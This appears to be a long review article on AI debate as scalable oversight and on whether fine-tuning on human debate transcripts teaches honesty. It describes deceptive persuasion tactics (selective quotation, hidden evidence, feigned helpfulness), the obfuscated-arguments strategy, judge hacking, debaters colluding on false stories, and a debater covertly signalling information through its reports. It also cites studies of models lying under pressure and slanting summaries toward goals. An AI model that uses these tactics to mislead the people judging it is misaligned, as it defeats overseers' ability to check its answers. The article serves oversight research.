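# Can human-written adversarial arguments train models to debate honestly?

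## What it would mean for a model to learn honest debate

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI debaters argue before a judge who knows less than they do. Either they defend opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer. The judge's verdict serves as the training signal. The aim is to help the judge correctly decide questions they could not have settled alone. Researchers consider debate a method of scalable oversight, which seeks ways for a weaker supervisor to give accurate feedback to a stronger system.

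Language models can train on some of the arguments that people have written for judges. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had student debaters at New York University defend assigned answers, some right and some wrong, to questions about short stories. A model trained on such text might learn to argue honestly, or it might only get better at defending whichever side it is assigned.

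### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original debate game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making a limited number of short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from going easy on the other. The method relies on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Where that holds, liars lose to opponents who expose them, and training on wins and losses should push both debaters towards the truth.

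One of their examples shows how a weak judge could settle a hard question this way. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and the judge has time to test one number but not to count them all. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty splits, they disagree about only one number, which the judge tests. Irving and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version with perfect players, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. They call this an analogy and do not expect real systems to get that far.

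Both the proof and the hope for honesty concern perfect play. Irving and colleagues expect debaters to be truthful at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. They propose to approach it by having copies of a model play each other, as Go programs do. Their introduction treats imitation as the method for easier tasks, which people can demonstrate themselves, and human-written statements appear only as an optional variant. Debaters also choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the proposal doesn't force either of them to lie. A collection of human arguments for assigned sides therefore differs from the plan in two ways, because people wrote the arguments and somebody else chose what they had to defend.

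Irving and colleagues assigned sides in a small experiment to test whether honesty wins. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit. One had to claim the correct label and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when given six pixels from a debate. The debate figure fell to 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit to a particular false label in advance. The result supports the hypothesis that honesty wins, but in a very restricted setting. The liar could choose pixels misleadingly but could not misreport one, and the game involved no language. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), said plainly that nothing guaranteed optimal play or correct statements.

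### Ways to train a debater

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most direct way to train a model on human text. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, giving each candidate a probability. SFT adjusts the model to make each word of an example text more probable given the words before it. It does this by minimising the sum of −log p(next word | words so far), which has no term for whether the text is true.

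Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of texts. A person or another model marks one text in each pair as better, and training makes that text more likely relative to the other. What the model learns depends on why the better text was preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the common form, measures the change in each text's likelihood against the model's starting point, which discourages the model from drifting too far. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model to predict people's ratings and then trains the main model to score well on it. Michael and colleagues point out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful.

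In self-play, copies of one model compete and training reinforces whatever the winner did. This requires a judge but no example arguments, and the opponent improves as fast as the debater does. The danger is judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors. Irving and colleagues admit that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds dangerous, but they argue that the obvious fix, rewarding both debaters for appearing honest, makes things worse because the debaters can collude on a consistent but false story.

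Developers can use these methods in sequence, for instance by fine-tuning on human debates and then switching to self-play. Identifying which step caused a change in the model then requires some care.

### What counts as honest

The word "honest" covers several different achievements here, and a model can manage one without the others.

In its simplest form, honest debate means that a model free to choose its side argues for the answer it believes is true. To test this, an experimenter needs to know what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides a procedure for finding out. The experimenter asks a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and, if the answers agree, treats them as its belief. The experimenter then raises the same fact in a situation that gives the model a reason to misstate it. A statement counts as a lie only if it contradicts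 the belief, so sincere mistakes are excluded. Across 27 models, more training computation went with more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honesty (−0.60), so a test of factual knowledge can't replace a test of honesty. An experimenter can apply the same method to debate by getting the model's neutral answer, letting it pick a side, and checking whether the two match.

A debater with an assigned side has no such choice, but it can still use evidence honestly by citing only what is true and hiding nothing decisive. MASK deliberately leaves out lies of omission, so measuring this requires another test. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) comes close to providing one. It gave models six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a summary under either a neutral prompt or one that gave the model an institution's goal, such as raising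 enrolment. It compared which facts each summary included, how much space and what position each fact got, whether the summary kept the numbers, and how the wording slanted the facts. Over 160 scenarios, the goal hardly changed which facts appeared. It changed the wording considerably, and a check for false statements would have missed most of this change. On a framing scale from −1 to 1, the twelve model configurations shifted by about 0.15 to 0.30 towards the goal.

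A debater assigned a false answer will usually lose if it meets this standard, because it must disclose all the decisive evidence. Training that rewards only wins therefore discourages honest use of evidence on the false side, and it would be surprising if the debater learned it from such training.

Learning honest debate could also mean producing accurate verdicts, where the debates lead judges to the right answer. The usual measure is judge accuracy. A related measure is the truth advantage, which is how much more often a debater wins when assigned the correct answer than when assigned the incorrect one. If copies of one model debate a two-answer question, judge accuracy equals one half plus half the truth advantage, so 70% accuracy means an advantage of 40 percentage points. This equation may not hold against a different opponent.

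A judge accuracy figure means little without a comparison, and the standard one is consultancy, in which one model or person argues to the judge, unopposed, for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of RLHF, with a single persuasive expert and a judge who cannot check the expert's claims. Some later researchers think it is too easy to beat. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that it handicaps the consultant by forcing it to defend answers it would never have given. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also ran an open version in which the consultant picks its own answer. Their judges, which were also language models, believed consultants who had picked wrongly as readily as those who had picked correctly.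 When an opponent argued back, the judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices but slightly less likely to accept right ones. Kenton and colleagues only prompted their models, so their results are evidence about the debate format but don't show what training on it would do.

These standards can give different results for the same debate, as an invented case shows. A judge must decide whether a town closed a bridge because of flood damage or corroded cables. Only the debaters can see the engineers' file. According to the file, water covered the deck for two days in March, an inspection found the deck sound, and the closure order cites the cables. A model assigned "flood damage" writes that the river covered the deck in March and that the council closed the bridge within weeks. Both statements are true, but the model leaves out the inspection. Its opponent quotes the closure order, and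 the judge correctly picks the cables. The verdict is accurate, but the first model used the evidence dishonestly. Because its side was assigned, the debate doesn't show which side it would have chosen.

Now suppose the model can choose its side. It argues for the cables, which it believes is the right answer, but supports its case with an inspector's warning that it made up. Its choice of side is sincere and the verdict is right, but its evidence is dishonest. Or suppose that both debaters overlook the closure order. The model sincerely argues for the flood, presents everything it found, and convinces the judge. It fully meets the first two standards, but the verdict is wrong.

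Even in formal protocols with strict rules, accurate verdicts leave debaters a lot of freedom in what they say. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a debater that keeps each report accurate enough to win while shifting it slightly to convey something unrelated to the question. The shift in any one round can be tiny, but the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

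### Two predictions about human arguments

The hopeful prediction is that human arguments teach skills that help the truth more than they help falsehood. A person defending an answer before a judge learns to quote the source, answer the objection that was raised, and find the flawed step in the opposing argument. The correct side usually has more to quote and fewer flawed steps. A model that learns these skills should therefore improve more at defending correct answers than incorrect ones, and its truth advantage should grow even if half of its training text defended falsehoods. Human examples might also help self-play get started, since a model that never produces a good rebuttal can't be rewarded for one.

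Sceptics expect the model to get better at arguing for whichever answer it is assigned. People assigned a wrong answer quote selectively, offer plausible misreadings and write in a confident tone, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to copy these habits as faithfully as any others. On this view, a trained model should beat a fixed, untrained opponent more often whether it defends the right answer or the wrong one, by similar amounts, and its truth advantage should stay about the same. The test needs a fixed opponent because when copies of the model debate each other, one side's gain is always the other's loss, which hides any general rise in skill.

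We can't infer much from either prediction about how a model chooses a side. Text written for assigned sides gives the model the side along with the question, so it teaches the model to argue for a given answer but not to choose one. Any change in which side the model chooses would be a side effect of the training.

Both predictions can also come true at once, because they concern different measurements. If both debaters argue more sharply, the judge may see more of the relevant evidence, since each debater quotes what the other left out. Accuracy may then rise even as each debater's own use of evidence gets worse. Whether it does depends heavily on the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested a format in which a critic could freely agree or disagree with another model's solution to a coding or logic problem. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models and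 made no difference for the other two. It helped where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairs that did not benefit, judges tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Five pairs is a small sample, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the result suggests that good refutations do not help a judge who does not check them.

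### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The prime-counting debate assumes that Bob knows which half of Alice's count is wrong. If he cannot count the primes either, he can only guess which half to challenge, even if he is sure her total is wrong. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, the main theoretical reason to doubt that truth wins in debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work by Barnes in 2020, where it arose naturally in experiments.

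A dishonest debater can deliberately build an argument whose flaw neither debater can find. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that looks as likely to be true as not, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two must be false, but nobody can say which without settling A. A slightly more careful version splits each statement again, leaving one falsehood among four statements, then among eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking the false one. Her opponent can only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge may have no way to tell the two cases apart. Better refutation skills, whether learned from human text or elsewhere, do not help when neither debater can find the flaw.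 People can also discover this trick, so a model could learn it from their transcripts.

In response, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) introduces debate rules under which the honest side wins with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with exponentially more. These rules require debaters to write out the whole argument in steps a human could judge, which removes the shortcut that made the prime-counting debate attractive.

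Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, keeps the shortcut and changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If Alice has hidden one that neither of them can locate, he can lower all his probabilities, and she cannot reliably point to one that is wrong. But Bob can do the same to a correct argument that needs every step to hold. The guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore requires her argument to be stable, meaning that its conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. Where no stable argument exists, some true claims are rejected, but false claims still gain no advantage on average. A July 2026 revision corrects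 an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

The condition is easier to picture in a successor protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In one example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so when Bob picks one at random from her supporting two thirds, he catches a lie with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four. Ten independent picks would all miss at most about 6% of the time. If she had said that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, she loses if he instead shows that her argument is too sensitive to such errors. Honesty is then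 each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does, whereas the earlier protocol guaranteed this only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do substantially better if the protocol can only query human judgements and assumes nothing about their structure.

All of these theorems describe what debaters can achieve once they have good strategies. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ask whether debaters would find such strategies if they had to infer how the judge decides from its verdicts. In some cases they construct, debaters who cooperate learn the right answers after a fixed number of mistakes, but debaters who oppose each other never learn them. A few wrong verdicts can also cause many more mistakes. For any constant d, a learner can master some problems with d mistakes if the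 judge is always right, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows like d times k.

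## The New York University debates over right and wrong answers

Researchers at New York University and their collaborators built the main collections of human arguments for assigned right and wrong answers, in three studies from 2022 and 2023. They measured how well judges did, and reported what the arguments contained, what the writers gained by winning, and how often the false side won. They did not train a debater in any of the studies, so the results don't show what a model would learn from the arguments.

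All three studies take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a multiple-choice reading test built from English texts of about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The question writers had read each text in full, and someone working under time pressure could answer only half of the questions. Careful human readers got 93.5% right. The test gives debate researchers an accepted answer to each question, tempting wrong answers, and a long text that they can withhold from the judge. Withholding the text makes the debaters experts relative to the judge, even though the stories (mostly old science fiction) are not technical.

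### Paid arguments that did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) described their dataset in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* as a first step towards training models to argue for two candidate answers. They hired 14 experienced freelance writers. Each writer read a story and defended one of two answers to each question, in at most 500 characters, with one to three short excerpts as evidence. The researchers asked the writers to cite excerpts in a uniform way so that a language model could learn the format more easily. They released 2,944 arguments about 112 passages, half of them for wrong answers.

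The writers got a flat fee per passage, plus a bonus of 10 cents for each judge they persuaded of a correct answer and 50 cents for each judge they persuaded of an incorrect one. The higher rate made up for the harder job, but it also meant that writers earned the largest bonuses by persuading judges of wrong answers. The writers weren't told which answers were correct until the judges had voted. They would usually have known from reading the whole story, though some of the false arguments may have been sincere.

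One question asks what showed the humility of Si Pond, a retiring space pilot. The correct answer is that he didn't realise he would count as a celebrity in a fashionable bar, and the wrong one is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer who had to defend the wrong answer quoted three real passages from the story, which show that Pond wanted only a modest income and would have preferred something more useful than a watch. The writer never addressed how Pond behaved at the banquet.

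To test the arguments, Parrish and colleagues gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with each story. Depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer, accuracy was 62.5% to 70.2% for judges who saw only the story, 72.3% to 74.0% for those who also saw the writers' excerpts, and 67.7% to 71.7% for those who saw the excerpts and the arguments. The excerpts helped, even though writers defending false answers had picked half of them, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them after being misled. Judges also slightly favored whichever answer had the longer argument, a tendency that a model trained to win would quickly learn to exploit.

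The arguments may have failed because nobody rebutted them. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had new writers rebut the existing arguments. They gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement, with the option to abstain. Without arguments, the judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With both rounds of argument, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer, the judges abstained more and the arguments made even less difference. None of these gaps was statistically significant. The bonuses again favoured the false side, and this time a writer defending a wrong answer earned the full 75 cents even if the judge abstained, so confusing the judge paid as much as convincing them.

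### Live debates about stories the judge could not read

Michael and colleagues changed the set-up so that the judge depended on the debaters. Their judges never saw the story. They could question the debaters between turns and decided when the debate ended, so a debater always had to expect another rebuttal.

Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotes. The software checked these quotes against the story and highlighted them, so the judge knew they were real. The two debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's and then took turns. After each round the judge gave a probability for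 each answer, which the debaters could see and respond to.

The judge's final score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% scored −1. Before the length penalty, a judge who put 90% on the right answer scored −0.15, and one who put 90% on the wrong answer scored −3.3. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe. A debater's score was log₂ of the probability the judge gave to the debater's own answer, so it rewarded persuasion whether or not the answer was correct. Moving the judge from 5% to 20% raised a debater's score by two points. The researchers also ranked people separately for their work on the correct and incorrect sides, which gave someone with a hopeless answer a reason to keep trying.

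The team collected 413 sessions. In the consultancies, the lone consultant had twice as much space per turn as each debater. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, replaced the human debaters in some sessions, but the judges were always people.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round (limit 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
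| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The comparison also wasn't fully controlled, because the team introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed over that time. Still, the 84% accuracy in debates is fairly close to the ceiling, which the researchers put at about 92.5% because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

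The study leaves unclear what the judges gained from the debates, because Michael and colleagues had no condition in which judges saw the quotes without the arguments. In the earlier studies, that comparison showed no benefit from the arguments. Some of the 84% accuracy may come from having two people with opposite aims pick out the relevant passages. The amount of quotation can't explain the result, since consultants quoted more per round than debaters did and their judges did worse.

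With GPT-4, there was no detectable difference between debate and consultancy, largely because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. It reused old quotes, and it sometimes revealed that its answer was wrong when a judge asked about the other one. Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues suspect that training GPT-4 to be helpful and honest partly explains its weakness. If so, a model trained to imitate these human consultants would learn a skill that its developers had tried to keep it from having.

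Researchers later fine-tuned a debater on these transcripts, so their size and balance matter. The human debates contain something like 830 speeches, half of them for wrong answers, which is very few for training a language model. If a trainer kept only the winners' speeches, about five in six would defend the correct answer, since honest debaters won 84% of the time. The same filter would work much less well on the consultancies. If half of the consultants were dishonest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that honest ones succeeded about 88% of the time and dishonest ones 40%. Nearly a third of the successful consultants would then have persuaded a judge of a wrong answer.

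### How people defended wrong answers

For their second study, Parrish and colleagues read four stories in full and rated every argument about them. Writers with the correct answer mostly pointed to facts in the text. Writers with a wrong answer were more inventive, and some took facts out of context or lied. The raters judged whether each writer had made the best case available for the assigned side, and arguments for wrong answers averaged 7.2 out of 10, slightly below the 7.5 for correct answers. On questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, the raters thought both answers could sometimes be defended in good faith.

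One of these exchanges is about an alien ship that has trapped some people. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters. In the wrong answer, the masters are bounty hunters. The honest writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The dishonest writer called this argument deceptive for hiding the masters' bad intentions, then claimed that the reader could infer the bounty hunters from context. A model trained on this text would get accusations of dishonesty from both sides, with no labels to show which were fair.

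Quotes were certified, so dishonest participants in Michael and colleagues' study could not invent evidence and relied instead on selective quotation and misleading interpretation. In a consultancy about a story called "Muck Man", the consultant had to argue that the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a human with a body altered for life on another planet, was superhuman powers. The correct answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. The consultant quoted a phrase about the advantages of changeling bodies, and the judge asked several times for the words around it. The consultant eventually supplied the start of the next sentence and then the sentence after that, but left out the seven words in between, according to which hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling. The judge noticed the gap, demanded the missing words and ended up 90% confident in the right answer after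 nine rounds. Michael and colleagues say such success was unusual in consultancies.

The participants also taught each other at regular feedback meetings, where they reviewed sessions that had gone wrong. Michael and colleagues list the advice that came out of these meetings. A dishonest consultant who is asked for evidence on the other side can say there is none, and can also benefit from looking cooperative, especially once the judge has become suspicious. Judges learned to ask for longer quotes from specific places and to distrust friendliness.

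Debaters had less room to mislead the judge because their opponents had read the story too. Some claimed that the source of a quote was unreliable. In a debate about who owned an asteroid, the honest debater quoted a character whose explanation of the relevant law matched the correct answer almost word for word, and the opponent replied that the character must be lying. Others tried to discredit evidence before it was presented, by warning the judge that any quote that seemed decisive was probably out of context. One dishonest debater ran out of arguments and asked for the judge's vote because it would be a nice thing to do.

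The rules did not forbid lying. Irving and colleagues had wanted judges to vote automatically against anyone caught in a lie, but these judges were told only to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. In practice they usually turned against a debater whose lie had been exposed, so the debates discouraged lies that an opponent could prove, including those told in support of the correct answer. In one debate, the person with the correct answer made up part of the plot because it seemed likely to help. The opponent objected, and the judge gave the wrong answer a 99% probability. A trainer who kept only the arguments for correct answers would therefore still keep some fabrications. The participants also rated how accurately each debater had represented the story, on a scale of one to five, and those ratings might make a better filter.

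### The same question as a debate and as a consultancy

Michael and colleagues illustrated the two formats with the same question. In the story "The Cool War", a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cuban agents in Stockholm. The judge has to decide whether he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats (the correct answer) or wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

In the debate, the dishonest debater had one very good quote, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans that his side favours "any disturbance close to the United States." The honest debater quoted a later passage, where the Cubans have been arrested and complain that a fat little Russian framed them. The judge at first preferred the dishonest side, 70% to 30%, having missed that the honest debater's quote mentioned weapons. The honest debater protested and explained that the sale comes before the arrest and that Pashkov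 needed someone to blame for a stolen ambulance. The next quote settled the question. Pashkov had taken an invoice for ammunition from the Cubans' room and left it on the seat of a stolen car for the police to find. When asked for more of the sale scene, the dishonest debater even quoted Pashkov pocketing the invoice. After three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

The consultant in the other session had to defend the wrong answer and kept using the same good quote. The judge was suspicious throughout and asked what someone arguing for the scapegoat answer would cite. In reply, the consultant mentioned the arrest, but the quotation stopped partway through the sentence about the weapons, just before the Cubans' complaint. The consultant blamed the length limit and offered to quote the rest next time, but never did. The consultant also described the arrest as a setback for Pashkov,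 saying he had just lost his partners, and added that anyone on the other side would have to slant their reading of the passage.

The consultant also readily sent the opening and the ending of the story when the judge asked for them, but neither contained anything damaging. After eleven rounds, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, but noted that evidence might be hidden. Here too, the judge had seen the invoice go into Pashkov's pocket but never learned where it went next.

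Almost every sentence the consultant quoted was genuine, so checking the quotes against the story would have found little wrong. The consultant was dishonest in cutting the quotation short and calling the victims partners. Supervised fine-tuning on this transcript would teach a model both tactics, along with the patient, helpful manner that made them effective. Michael and colleagues chose this pair because the outcomes differed, so it illustrates the gap between the formats but doesn't show how large that gap is.

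### Where the judges' mistakes came from

Michael and colleagues reviewed every human session in which the judge chose wrongly and tagged the causes, often several per session. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater neglected important evidence in the story. Judges missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the failed debates, and in 25% they ended the debate after one round, before either debater could reply to the other. These percentages come from only about two dozen failures in each format, so 46% means roughly eleven debates.

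The researchers conclude that debate should improve as debaters become more skilled, because they would miss less evidence, while consultancy should get worse, because better consultants would hide more. The change from GPT-4 to skilled humans fits this, since accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy. The conclusion would also fit the hopeful prediction about training on human arguments, that general skill at arguing helps the truth more than falsehood.

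The error analysis is weaker support than it looks, however, because it covers only the debates that the honest side lost, where one would expect to find mistakes by honest debaters. The dishonest side lost about 130 debates, and nobody counted the opportunities it missed in those. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have missed stronger dishonest strategies, and that such mistakes are hard to spot because somebody would have to think of the better lie and then guess whether it would have worked. They expected that only trained AI debaters would search hard enough to settle this.

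### Human and AI judges compared

Training debaters on that scale takes far more verdicts than people can give, so Michael and colleagues proposed training an AI judge on human verdicts and having people correct it along the way. This assumes that debate helps an AI judge roughly as it helps a person. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human and AI judges on the same debates. A model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote all the arguments, so the study provides evidence about judges but not about human-written arguments.

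The debates concerned 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments such as supersonic aircraft and bioprinted organs. The debaters knew more than the judges but had no hidden text to draw on, and many judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Each judge chose the statement they thought was true, read a three-round debate and chose again. Among 92 judges, accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4% switched the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

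The two groups differed less in final accuracy than in improvement. The debate group started ten points lower and finished with 53 right out of 92 (57.6%), against 39 out of 80 in the consultancy group, a gap that chance could easily produce. The debate group's result is also well below the 84% at New York University, where debaters could prove their claims with certified quotes. Combining judges helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups went from 45.8% to 65.3%.

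The AI judges gave mixed results, which the paper's title somewhat oversimplifies. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and three other commercial models hardly changed. These judges could already assess most of the statements correctly without a debate, which left little room for improvement, so their results don't prove that AI judges can't follow one. The results for the three small open models are more worrying because all of them got worse after reading the debates. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so a debater trained on its verdicts would have won about as often with false statements as with true ones.

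## Fine-tuning a debater on human transcripts, then on self-play

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on the New York University students' debate transcripts mixed with debates by GPT-4. They then trained it further through self-play, in which copies of the model debated each other. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether human arguments for assigned sides can make a model debate honestly. The model became much better at winning and its judge became slightly more accurate, but the researchers measured both gains during self-play, after the training on human text had ended, so it is harder to tell what the human text contributed.

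### Imitation has no term for truth

A speech in one of these debates responds to a story s, a question q and an assigned side z. If the words of the speech are a₁, a₂ and so on, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises

L = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | s, q, z, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

summed over all the speeches in the data. In later turns the model also reads the earlier speeches. The correct answer, y, appears nowhere in this formula. The model doesn't receive it as an input and doesn't have to predict it. Every debate supplies speeches with z set to the right answer and speeches with z set to the wrong one, and both kinds count equally. If someone relabelled the whole dataset so that every right answer became wrong and every wrong answer right, the loss would be the same, and so would the trained model.

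The truth can still influence the model indirectly. People write differently when they have to defend a wrong answer, and the model can read the story. If it can tell which answer the story supports, that knowledge will help it predict the next word slightly better. But it would use the knowledge to write like someone with a good case when its assigned answer is right and like someone with a bad case when it is wrong.

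With unlimited data, a capable enough model would become a copy of the student debaters. Judges would be right 84% of the time when two such copies debated, as they were with the students, which is a truth advantage of 68 percentage points. The copies would also quote as selectively as the students did. Imitation can therefore pass on the advantage that the truth had among the people who wrote the text, but nothing in the loss increases it.

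Even if we trained only on winning arguments, the model would still learn to defend wrong answers, because its assigned side is an input. Out of 100 debates like the students', this filter would keep 84 honest arguments and 16 deceptive ones that fooled a judge, instead of 100 of each. Since it removes the 84 deceptive arguments that failed, the model would have fewer examples of defending a wrong answer, but better ones.

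The filter would teach the model more about the truth if the trainer also removed the assigned side from the input. The model would then have to work out which answer the winner had defended, which would be the correct one 84% of the time. But it would be learning which answer judges pick, so if their mistakes in the other 16% of cases follow a pattern, such as favouring longer arguments, a good enough model would learn that pattern too.

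Arnesen and colleagues picked the human debates at random instead of filtering them this way, so about half of the speeches argued for wrong answers.

### The debater and its judge

Arnesen and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta already trained to follow instructions. They used a version that another company had adapted to read much longer texts, because the debater needs the whole story. They fine-tuned it on 2,574 debate speeches, of which only 564 (22%) came from humans, across 97 debates. The other 2,010 came from 335 debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which Khan, Hughes and colleagues had collected for an earlier study of AI debate. GPT-4-Turbo had written 32 versions of each of these speeches, and a selection step had kept the most persuasive. Most of the text that the debater imitated therefore came from a model and was chosen for how well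 it defended an assigned side. The researchers also mixed in 1,716 ordinary examples of following instructions so that the model would not forget how to do so.

They trained a separate consultant in the same way. It learned from 2,530 speeches, of which 458 were human.

The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, also needed training. Before training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time even though they were right only half the time, so it must have agreed with at least 44% of those who were wrong. Using such a judge would have made consultancy look bad for reasons unrelated to the format. Arnesen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the judge on 851 debates and 760 consultancies, using the verdicts and confidence levels of the people who had judged them. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong. They then measured the judge's confidence by the probability it gave to each debater's name, which matched its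 accuracy better than the percentages it wrote out.

Humans supplied a fifth of the speeches in the experiment and the verdicts on which the judge was based. The reward never used the correct answers.

The debates were shorter and more rigid than the students' had been. Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then one reply. The judge read all four speeches but could not ask questions or see the story. Software marked which quotations actually appeared in the text. The instructions set winning as each debater's goal and asked for evidence to support every statement.

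### Learning from debates against itself

After the imitation stage, the model debated copies of itself. To find out which speeches worked, Arnesen and colleagues used a method they call branching rollouts. They picked one side of a debate as the target, which wrote two different opening speeches, and its opponent wrote one. For each of the two resulting first turns, the target then wrote two different replies. This made four complete debates, and the judge scored them all.

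Suppose the judge's final confidence in the target's answer is 70% and 50% in the two debates that began with opening X, and 40% and 30% in the two that began with opening Y. X then scores 60% and Y scores 35%, the averages of their branches. Each reply's score is the judge's confidence at the end of its branch. The tree yields three pairs of speeches to learn from, one pair of openings and two pairs of replies.

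Standard direct preference optimisation (DPO) would record only that X beat Y. Arnesen and colleagues changed it to use the size of the gap as well. They first turn the two scores, r₀ and r₁, into a target preference:

P = σ(γ(r₀ − r₁))

Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and γ, which they set to 7 for debate, controls how much a gap in confidence matters. For X and Y, P is σ(7 × 0.25), or about 0.85. They then compute the preference that the model itself implies:

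P_θ = σ(β[log(π_θ(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x))])

In this formula, x is everything the debater has read, y₀ and y₁ are the two speeches, π_θ is the probability the model in training assigns to a speech, and π_ref is the probability the model assigned to it before this stage. Each fraction measures how much more likely a speech has become. The constant β, set to 0.5, limits how far the model moves from where it was before this stage.

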